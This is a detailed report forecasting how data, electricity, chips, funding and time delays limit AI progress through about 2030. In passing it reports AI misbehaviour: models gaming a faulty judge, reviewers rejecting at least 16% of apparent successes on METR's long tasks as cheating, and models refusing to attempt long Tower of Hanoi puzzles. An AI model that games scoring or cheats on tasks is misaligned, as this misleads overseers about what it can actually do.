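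Synthetic text can still help where good text is scarce. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports one Nvidia test in which adding synthetic legal text to a smaller model's pretraining raised its average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7.

Producing enough synthetic text is fairly easy. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, slightly more than DeepSeek's whole dataset. Good synthetic text takes more computation. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that generating text good enough for a model with ten times the generator's training computation would take about as much computation as training the new model, doubling the total.

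The main worry is model collapse, in which rare parts of the original data disappear as successive models train on the output of earlier ones. *The Curse of Recursion*, by Shumailov and colleagues, described this effect, according to the summary in KubeDojo's *The Data Exhaustion Limit*. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fact appears in one of 1,000 documents, and a model trained on them writes 1,000 new ones, mentioning the fact at the same average rate. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents contains the fact, in which case no later model can learn it. After five rounds, the chance that the fact has vanished is about 73%.

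If developers keep the original documents and add the new ones, the fact can't vanish. This is much closer to what they do. DatologyAI started its rewriting from selected web documents, and DeepSeek filters mass-produced machine text out of its web data to reduce the risk of collapse.

Mandal and colleagues also point to several experiments in which a model improved after training on another model's predictions or its own. They explain that predictions contain more information than the correct answer alone. If the next word is "Wednesday", a good model will also give "Tuesday" a fair probability and "banana" almost none, so the learner can pick up which words are alike. Their own models also kept training on the real text, so the result doesn't contradict Shumailov's finding about models that lose access to it. The risk of collapse is a good reason to preserve human text, but it is weak evidence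 that progress will stop.

### Practice that a program can score

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs very little human data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, started from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and generated trillions of tokens while attempting them, or roughly 100,000 for each human token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that flattery has no effect on the program that scores the attempts.

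Most open-ended requests have no such program. For these, DeepSeek-V4's developers wrote marking criteria and had the model itself judge answers against them, while also training it to judge better. They report needing only a small set of human labels. This method lets models practice many more skills, but a model that learns to score well with a faulty judge may not get better at the task.

### Does reinforcement learning add skills or draw them out?

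If reinforcement learning creates new skills, checkable skills can keep improving after the training text runs out. If it only makes a model more reliable at what pretraining already taught it, the shortage of text will eventually limit checkable skills too.

Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. According to Nesov, models trained with reinforcement learning did better when k was small, but the base models, which had only been pretrained, overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. Extending the reinforcement learning from 150 steps to 450 hardly moved the crossing point and sometimes lowered it.

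The invented figures below show how this can happen. The base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on four-fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 200 | 98% | 80% |

Those who think reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing skills conclude that the base model could already solve everything the trained model can, and more. As further evidence, Nesov cites a separate study in which 1,000 worked examples were enough to bring ordinary models to a level comparable with models trained by reinforcement learning.

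However, a base model's high score at large k may include many right answers reached through bad reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, for example, pure guessing has a 33% chance of hitting it at least once in 400 attempts. Wen and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited in *G3PO* (2026), disagree with Yue and colleagues and argue that checkable rewards do encourage correct reasoning.

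*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that reinforcement learning can help create skills, but only when something else, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information, lets the model reach solutions it would otherwise never try. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 64 attempts give it about a 6% chance of producing even one success to learn from. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, it has almost no chance. Training on easier versions of the problem first can raise the odds enough for the model to learn, because each version it masters makes it more likely to solve the next.

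Yue and colleagues' result probably holds for short training runs on a fixed set of problems, but it is weak evidence about the much longer runs that came later. The continued fast growth in time horizons since then doesn't settle the dispute, because developers also improved pretraining over the same period. A better test would be to find problems that a base model fails to solve in, say, a million attempts, train it at length on other problems, then have it retry the original ones and grade its reasoning as well as its answers.

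Even on the pessimistic reading, practical gains could be large. A user who gets one correct program in 50 attempts, and can't tell which one it is, has nothing useful. For forecasting purposes, raising the success rate to 90% gives that user a new capability.

### Why the shortage is uneven

The dates above, 2028 to 2032, apply best to skills that models learn from ordinary public text, such as summarising reports, general knowledge and writing in English. Models can learn these skills from the whole stock of public text, so the training data for them runs short later than the data for other skills that depend on human text.

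Less common languages and specialist subjects are short of text already. They can borrow from the rest of the dataset, though. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small amount of scarce text with plenty of ordinary text. The best number of passes over the scarce part reached 15 to 20, compared with about four when the whole dataset repeats. The number of passes is:

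r = h × D_total / D_scarce

Here h is the share of training that goes to the scarce text. Suppose a language has 50 billion tokens and the whole run has 30 trillion (invented figures). Four passes would fill 0.7% of the training, and 20 passes 3.3%. Extra passes help less than new text, and the best number of passes fell as models got larger. The largest model in the study had only 805 million parameters, so 20 passes may be too many for a leading model.

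Training on more text of slightly lower quality can work better than repeating the best text. In the same study, the top 1% of documents by quality gave a loss of 2.80 after long training, while a larger set from the top 10% gave 2.33. Developers can also translate text from other languages. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia translated English documents into twelve languages, mostly from India. In its tests, devoting 10% of training to Indic text brought substantial gains, and larger shares added progressively less. Translated text can teach a model grammar and vocabulary, but it won't contain much local knowledge that was missing from the English originals.

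Programming, mathematics and games are the least exposed to a data shortage, because models can generate their own scored practice. Developers still need new problems at the right difficulty, and human-written code is scarcer than it may seem. Nvidia's latest collection of fresh code from GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, has 173 billion tokens, about half a percent of DeepSeek's dataset. But a small set of good problems can provide a lot of training when a program can mark a million attempts at them.

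Training data is most limited for skills that need people or instruments to collect it. Epoch AI expects specialist data to be crucial where learning from other data is unlikely to transfer and where collecting it takes special knowledge or equipment. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on databases of structures that laboratories had already measured. Robots have nothing like the web to learn from, and feedback on long projects arrives slowly.

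If 1,000 doctors each wrote 2,000 words a day explaining their decisions, they would produce about 670 million tokens in 250 days, or 0.002% of DeepSeek's dataset. Doubling that would take twice as many doctors or twice as long, however many chips the developer owned. The notes could still be far more useful than their size suggests if each case came with a confirmed diagnosis, because a program could then score a model's attempts to diagnose it. But doctors can confirm diagnoses only as fast as test results come back and patients recover or get worse.

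## Third step: working out how far electricity, chips and construction let AI grow

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training computation could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by then, and that electricity would run short before chips did. Its method is still useful, although training runs have been much smaller than the trend implied.

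### The power one training run needs

The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, and about 1,700 watts including its share of networking, other processors and cooling. The 16,000 chips therefore needed about 27 megawatts (MW).

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI didn't expect it to need 5,000 times the power:

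| Expected change by 2030 | Reduction in power needed |
|---|---|
| Chips get more efficient, by 1.28 times a year | 4 times |
| Chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones | 2 times |
| Training runs last longer | 3 times |
| All three together | 24 times |

Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200, and 200 times 27 MW is roughly 6 gigawatts (GW). American data centres were using about 20 GW in total at the time. Longer runs lower the power needed at any moment but don't save energy. Llama 3.1 took 72 days to train, so a run three times as long would take about seven months.

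Epoch AI expected the largest single sites to have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. By linking sites across the United States, the company with the most power could put about 8 GW into one training run. This assumes that 30 GW is available for AI nationwide, that the company has a third of it, and that it uses 80% of its share for the run. Estimates for such a linked run ranged from 2 to 45 GW, so 6 GW looked feasible but far from certain.

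### What a training run used in 2026

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training computation.

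A run of 10^26 FLOP takes little power. Suppose it lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and each chip performs 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is 40% of an H100's top speed with 8-bit numbers, a common assumption because chips spend some of their time waiting.

chips = 10^26 / (8.64 × 10^6 × 8 × 10^14) ≈ 14,500

power = 14,500 × 1,700 watts ≈ 25 MW

With 16-bit numbers, the chips run at half the speed, so the run needs 29,000 chips and about 50 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with an estimated 946 MW, not counting cooling. It could power nearly 40 of the 25 MW runs at once.

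If training compute grows fourfold a year from Llama 3.1, it will reach about 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, more than ten times what Anthropic says most Claude models used. That statement doesn't cover every Claude model or any other company's models. Nesov, whose data estimates appear in the previous step, says in a reply to backslashN that the largest Claude models may have used more. He guesses that Anthropic's next big run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. Running it for 100 days on H100s would need about 740 MW, and newer chips would need less. Even this run would fit inside Colossus 2.

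A shortage of electricity is therefore unlikely to stop developers from training a better model in the next few years. It could slow them only by limiting everything else they do with their chips.

### Where the rest of the computation goes

The example run uses about 35 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid a little under $2 per H100-hour in 2024, so the run would cost about $70 million at that price. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which means the run would make up less than 1% of that quarter's spending.

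Developers use the rest for experiments, other training runs and serving customers. Good figures on the split are rare. According to Epoch AI's documentation, research and training took most of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited figures. Their sample disclosure gives 64% to research on capabilities, 19% to customers, 4% to safeguards, 4% to other research and 7% to idle chips. These percentages are illustrative and don't come from a company's accounts. The share that goes to customers has probably risen, because Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026.

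Experiments matter because researchers discover better algorithms by trying ideas out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. Doubling it while the supply of chips stays the same makes progress only 46% faster, because the extra ideas have to be tested on the same chips. Growing research computation 2.6-fold a year speeds up progress by about 54% a year, even with no extra labour. If that growth falls to 1.4-fold, the speed-up drops to 16%. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, but some dependence on experiments is hard to avoid. A power shortage would therefore slow algorithmic progress too, even though the final training runs are small.

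For this reason a forecaster should follow a developer's total power use. OpenAI had 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would need 51 GW by the end of 2028. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection of 50 GW for all American AI data centres in 2030, so the growth in OpenAI's power use will almost certainly slow before the end of 2028.

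### Chips are outgrowing the power supply

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips run agents faster than their raw speed suggests.

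If computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and chips become 1.28 times as efficient each year, the power needed doubles annually. The efficiency trend has held so far. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB200 does 2.53 times the work of an H100 for 1.44 times the power, an efficiency gain of about 1.33-fold a year over roughly two years.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold chips with the computing power of more than 13 million H100s. If they were all as efficient as the Nvidia chips OpenAI and Anthropic use, they would need about 14 GW of power. If that demand doubled every year, it would reach about 110 GW at the end of 2028 and 450 GW at the end of 2030. American power plants produced an average of 477 GW in 2023 for all uses. Chip makers might be able to sustain this growth, but power companies would have to build far faster than they now plan.

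The projection Horton cites for the United States, from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, implies growth of about 1.6-fold a year. Even that may be too optimistic, because customers now commonly wait more than five years for a large gas turbine. High-voltage transformers, which both the public grid and large private networks need, have also been taking five years or more. Horton also cites a Bloomberg count in which only a third of the 12 GW of American data centre campuses planned for 2026 was under construction.

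Transformer makers have reason to expand slowly. American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but demand then fell sharply. By 2005 ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, was closing factories and cutting a tenth of its transformer staff. Manufacturers that remember this will want firm orders before building factories to meet demand from AI.

In *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026), Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules that developers count on. Local opposition adds to the delays. New York State imposed a moratorium on new data centres in 2026, and in November voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Developers can still build elsewhere, so these measures probably do more to delay projects and raise their cost than to cap the national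 total.

Supporters of off-grid power reply that developers can avoid the queue with private networks of solar panels and batteries, which factories can produce quickly. Horton agrees that this could work for a 100 MW site, but says it wouldn't work for a campus of several gigawatts, which needs high-voltage transformers. His objection matters less if most of the demand consists of separate experiments and customer requests, because a developer could spread these over many 100 MW sites. A 25 MW training run would fit in one of them. Managing dozens of sites would cost more, but it would be better than waiting five years for a transformer.

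The table shows how much a shortfall would matter. It starts from 5 GW in 2025 and assumes efficiency keeps improving 1.28-fold a year. The 25 GW and 10 GW outcomes are illustrative.

| American AI power in 2030 | Yearly growth in power | Yearly growth in computation | Total growth in computation, 2025 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | 1.58-fold | 2.0-fold | 34-fold |
| 25 GW | 1.38-fold | 1.8-fold | 17-fold |
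| 10 GW | 1.15-fold | 1.5-fold | 7-fold |

If builders deliver only half the projected power, computation in 2030 will be about where it would otherwise have been in 2029. Better algorithms would reduce the effect of this one-year delay. If they cut the computation needed for a given result about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the combined yearly gain from computation and algorithms would be about 11-fold instead of 12-fold. Algorithms can keep improving at that rate only while researchers have enough chips for their experiments.

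### Bigger projects take longer

A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days, but larger projects require construction. Epoch AI estimated how the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, grows with the investment:

| Main task | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
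| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in computation adds about a year to the delay. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because a mistake would be ruinous. They will probably fund a smaller step and see what the resulting AI earns before deciding on the next, so the delays add up. Suppose each tenfold step used to take three years. If the next three steps take four, five and six years, a thousandfold increase takes 15 years instead of nine.

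Epoch AI applied this reasoning to OpenAI, whose stock of computing equipment was worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. Longer lead times delayed OpenAI's projected trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to about 2035.

The same analysis gives reasons for doubt. xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, when such projects usually took up to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could push projects through. Investors may also learn to judge a model's value before it goes on sale, which would remove the wait between steps.

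Spending growth had not slowed by late 2026. You reports that OpenAI's spending on computation was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold that Epoch AI started from. But this spending was for computation in buildings planned years earlier, and the campuses delayed in 2026 would have supplied growth in 2027 and 2028. Lead times are a good reason to expect slower growth from about 2028, though the five-year delay is only a rough guess.

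### How long the money can keep growing

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov focuses on funding. From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. Only about 1.4-fold of that came from cheaper computation, and the rest from higher spending. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that pace, it would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

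Nesov considers $140 billion barely plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops rising, growth falls to 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase like the one from 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years instead of six.

One reader of the essay objected that chip prices would fall as Nvidia's profit margins shrink. Nesov answered that removing the margins entirely would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another reader thought that factories would keep expanding and put the later growth rate at 1.56-fold, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. A third said that better methods for using existing chips take years to run out, so a sharp slowdown in computation by 2029 might not show in AI progress until 2031 or 2032.

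Evidence from 2026 suggests money is easier to raise than Nesov feared. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for a little over 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lent $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 GW of capacity. Together, the chips and data centres come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the figure of up to $50 billion that The Information attributes to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. At that rate, Nesov's $140 billion system would have a capacity of about 3 GW, and the 6 GW system for Epoch AI's 2030 run would cost about $270 billion.

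The lenders relied on the chip maker Broadcom as well as Anthropic. Broadcom promised to cover up to $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the chip debt. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 GW by 2028. If Broadcom gave the same guarantee for each gigawatt, it would be promising up to about $580 billion. Lenders might reasonably doubt that any one supplier could pay that much in a downturn, when several AI companies might default together.

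Anthropic's statement about training computation also weakens Nesov's forecast. He expected the systems of 2026 to train models with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, at least 40 times what most Claude models used. If better algorithms can produce leading models on much smaller systems, it matters less if the largest systems stop growing.

Total spending can't keep multiplying indefinitely. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that a further acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. If investment doubled every year, it would reach $16 trillion in four years, about half the size of the American economy. Funding probably won't be the binding limit in 2027, but it could be by 2029 or 2030 unless revenue grows nearly as fast as investment.

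### How far physics lets chips improve

More efficient chips would ease the shortage of electricity, but physics limits how efficient they can become. The Landauer bound gives the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature the bound is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. An H100 running at full speed with 8-bit numbers uses about 3.5 × 10^(−13) joules per operation, more than 100 million times the bound.

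Ordinary chips can't come near closing that gap. One arithmetic operation erases many bits, and chips also lose energy when data moves along wires and current leaks from transistors. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated these losses for CMOS, the technology in nearly all present chips, and concluded that it could become about 200 times as efficient as it was then.

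At 1.28-fold a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years, until the mid-2040s. Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 needs only a fourfold improvement from 2024. Physics therefore won't limit growth this decade. Further ahead, growth would depend on more electricity, better algorithms or a different kind of chip.

### Which capabilities a power shortage would slow

Limits on electricity, chips and construction affect long tasks for AI agents the most, because both training and using the agents take so much computation. A model needs about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it writes. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 10,000 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. The table uses the invented task sizes from the start of the report, one for answering a short legal question and one for rebuilding a large program.

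| Task | Tokens per attempt | Computation for all 500,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | 2,000 | 10^21 FLOP |
| Rebuilding a large program | 200 million | 10^26 FLOP |

Practising the rebuilds takes as much computation as the whole training of a large Claude model. A developer that lost half its electricity could still practise legal questions as much as it liked but would have to cut back on the rebuilds. The length of task that the best models can finish has been growing about tenfold a year. If the number of tokens rises in proportion, so does the computation needed to practise the longest tasks they can finish, and a supply that only doubles each year can't keep up for long. Developers can respond by training on shorter tasks and hoping the skill carries over to longer ones, or by teaching models to waste fewer tokens.

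The shortage of computing capacity in April 2026 followed this pattern on a small scale. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that heavy users of AI agents strained the supply, and that Anthropic's customers faced stricter usage limits and more outages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, so they can run short by guessing too low. The shortage was therefore not necessarily caused by a lack of electricity.

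AI research would also slow down early, because it needs agents working on long tasks as well as chips for experiments. A developer under financial pressure may also move chips from research to paying customers. Users would notice little at first, but algorithms would improve more slowly, and eventually so would every capability that depends on them.

Short tasks such as translation, summaries and everyday questions would hardly be affected, because developers already save computation by sending simple questions to small models, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes. In mathematics, work on textbook problems would probably continue as before, while searches for new proofs, which can occupy many agents for days, would probably have to compete for chips. Skills held back by a lack of new measurements from laboratories or hospitals would improve at almost the same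 pace as before.

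## Fourth step: working out the limits set by time

Extra chips speed up only the work that developers can divide among them. Other work has to happen in order, which causes delays in three places. A training run has room for a limited number of steps, because each step builds on the one before. The result of a long task may take weeks to arrive, so a model gets few chances to learn from such tasks. And a finished model may answer too slowly for the job. These delays hold back different capabilities and have different remedies, but forecasters often confuse them.

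### Delay inside a training run

A language model is a stack of layers, often about a hundred. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so the layers have to run in order. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, typically millions of tokens. The chips then work back through the layers to calculate how to adjust each parameter. The next step uses the adjusted parameters, so it can't start until this one is finished.

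Within a step, many chips can share the arithmetic by splitting large grids of numbers into smaller pieces. But halving the width of a square piece cuts the arithmetic to an eighth and the data that must be moved only to a quarter, so when the pieces get small enough, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated this effect for three-month runs on H100s in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). Efficiency fell noticeably above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for models that use all their parameters for every token, and above about 7 × 10^28 for sparse models. Larger runs are still possible, but they waste more and more of the chips' capacity.

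A harder limit, the latency wall, comes from the short delay before each operation, which doesn't shrink when developers add chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simplified derivation for a model with 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds per operation:

1. Each layer needs two operations on the way up and two on the way back. That makes 480 operations in a row, which take at least 4.3 milliseconds.
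2. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 1.8 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens a step, the model can read at most 7,200 trillion tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount of text for a model with 360 trillion parameters.
5. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, the run takes about 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP.

Epoch AI rounds this to 2 × 10^31. Its broader study of growth to 2030 put the limit between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32. The range is wide because the limit rises with the square of both the batch size and the length of the run, so a nine-month run could be nine times as large as a three-month one.

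### How far larger batches can help

Doubling the batch halves the number of steps needed to read the same text. This works well up to the critical batch size. A batch is a sample of text, and the model uses it to estimate which adjustments will help. A larger sample gives a better estimate, but once the estimate is good, more text adds little:

improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + b_crit / b)

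Here b is the batch size and b_crit is the critical batch size. A batch of the critical size achieves half the largest possible improvement, and a batch ten times as large achieves 91%. The larger batch therefore uses ten times the computation for 1.8 times the progress.

The critical batch size grows as models improve, but researchers disagree about how fast. For their main estimate of about 10^28 FLOP, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training computation. If it grows with roughly the cube root, as DeepSeek's researchers reported, chips would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. A third relation, from Zhang and colleagues, gives about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The highest estimate is more than 100,000 times the lowest, so 10^28 is a cautious guess and could easily be too low.

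Later experiments are mildly encouraging. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025) measured the critical batch size directly and found that it changed similarly during training in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They matched an earlier model's loss with 43% fewer steps by starting with small batches and enlarging them as training went on. If that saving held for the largest runs, it would raise the latency wall about threefold. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that the critical batch size depends mostly on how many tokens a model has trained on and hardly at all on the model's size. Developers who train on more text per parameter need more steps, but they can use larger batches.

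Developers could also build wider models with fewer layers, though there is little published research on how much this would reduce performance. Better connections between chips would also raise the limits, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect an increase of a factor of 100 at most.

The training runs of 2026 were far below both limits. Most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is at least 200 times below the point where efficiency falls and 200,000 times below the latency wall. Even Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next big run, 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, is 13 times below the point where efficiency falls. If training compute grows fourfold a year, runs would start to lose efficiency about two years after one of that size, or about four years after one of 10^26 FLOP. Text would run short well before the latency wall, since a run that large would need 7,200 trillion tokens,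 more than 200 times DeepSeek's dataset. A forecast for this decade can therefore leave out the latency wall.

### Why training runs rarely last more than nine months

Developers could fit in more steps by training for longer, but a long run ties them to the methods and chips they had at the start. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a fixed date. If it starts later, it has less time to train but can use better algorithms and hardware. The value of the run is then proportional to:

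L × e^(−gL)

A training run's value is highest when L = 1/g, where L is its length in years and g is the yearly rate of progress, expressed as a natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* uses this rule. In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. That makes g about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

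| Length of run | Value compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Extra training time stops helping after nine months, but this isn't a strict limit, because a developer who trains for a year loses only 6%. The best training length is shorter when progress is faster, and falls below six months if algorithms improve sixfold a year.

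*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests Epoch AI's argument against real training runs. In a reply to the post, a defender of the argument still expects training runs to last no more than about a year, but says that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

Training time for leading models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If total training computation had been growing fourfold a year until then, it would grow only 2.9-fold a year afterward, unless developers added chips faster.

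### Delay in feedback

In reinforcement learning, a model can't learn from an attempt until the score arrives. If the score takes 30 days to arrive, a nine-month run has time for nine successive rounds.

| Time to score an attempt | Successive rounds in nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 388,800 |
| 1 hour | 6,480 |
| 1 day | 270 |
| 30 days | 9 |

A developer could make 100,000 attempts in each round, but they would all come from the same version of the model. Similarly, a farmer with a thousand fields can compare a thousand kinds of wheat in a summer, but still has to wait until the next year to sow seed from the best one.

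The delay depends on clock time, which can differ greatly from other measures of a task's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. It also cites Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business and a run can exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. A program that would take a person a week to write may take an AI a few hours, and a computer can then test it in minutes. Feedback is slow mainly when the result depends on events outside the computer, such as a laboratory experiment or a customer's decision to renew a contract.

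A simulation can run through months of events in minutes, but what the model learns is useful only where the simulation is accurate. A sales agent trained on simulated customers who never get annoyed will learn bad habits.

### How little a pass or fail can teach

Long tasks also give a model little information to learn from for each token it writes. The philosopher Toby Ord measures this information in bits in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

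Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information. A well-trained model can already predict much of the text, so late in pretraining each new token provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a success-or-failure signal, which provides at most 1 bit.

| Kind of training | Tokens for each result | Most information per token |
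|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 1 | about 3 bits |
| Reasoning problems | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Long agent tasks | 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

A million attempts at a million-token task would produce a trillion tokens but at most a million bits of information, or 125 kilobytes. Pretraining on the same number of tokens could supply about 375 gigabytes. Predictable results carry even less information. If the model succeeds 99% of the time, each result carries only 0.08 bits, which is a problem for developers who want to make a fairly reliable model extremely reliable.

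Ord also gives reasons to treat these figures with caution. Scores for partial success can carry more than one bit. The figures are upper limits, and a model may not learn everything it is offered. Some bits are far more useful than others. For example, whether a program worked matters more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

METR's November 2026 tests showed progress on long tasks speeding up. If information per token determined how fast AI improves, that progress should have slowed, because a task that takes ten times as many tokens yields a tenth of the information per token.

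The speed-up may be partly a one-time catch-up. Developers who raise reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of their training computation multiply its share by 50, but after that they can at most double it. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted for this reason that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, and a comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the speed-up would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

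Another explanation is that small gains in accuracy add up over a long task, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, it has an even chance of finishing a task of this many steps:

steps = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. A model can practise individual steps on short tasks, which give much more information per token, and then apply that accuracy to long tasks.

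Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests that fixing serious bugs in training software can speed up progress more than long tasks slow it down. He also thinks some models failed because they didn't persist. When researchers asked models to solve large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, the models worked out that this would take hundreds of moves and refused to try. They could easily have written a program to solve the puzzles. Persistence may take very few bits of information to learn and help with almost every long task.

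Cheating explains a little of the progress. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks longer than eight hours. Removing them would lower a 50% success rate to 42%. But a constant share of cheating would inflate every long-task score without producing years of growth.

Ord's calculation is therefore a poor guide to how fast models improve at skills that developers train directly. Ord himself predicted that reinforcement learning would keep producing deep, narrow skills but fewer unplanned ones. METR's tasks can't test this prediction well because they come mostly from software work, which developers train on heavily. For a skill that no developer is targeting, a forecaster should expect less spillover from reinforcement learning than there was from pretraining.

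### An experiment on length alone

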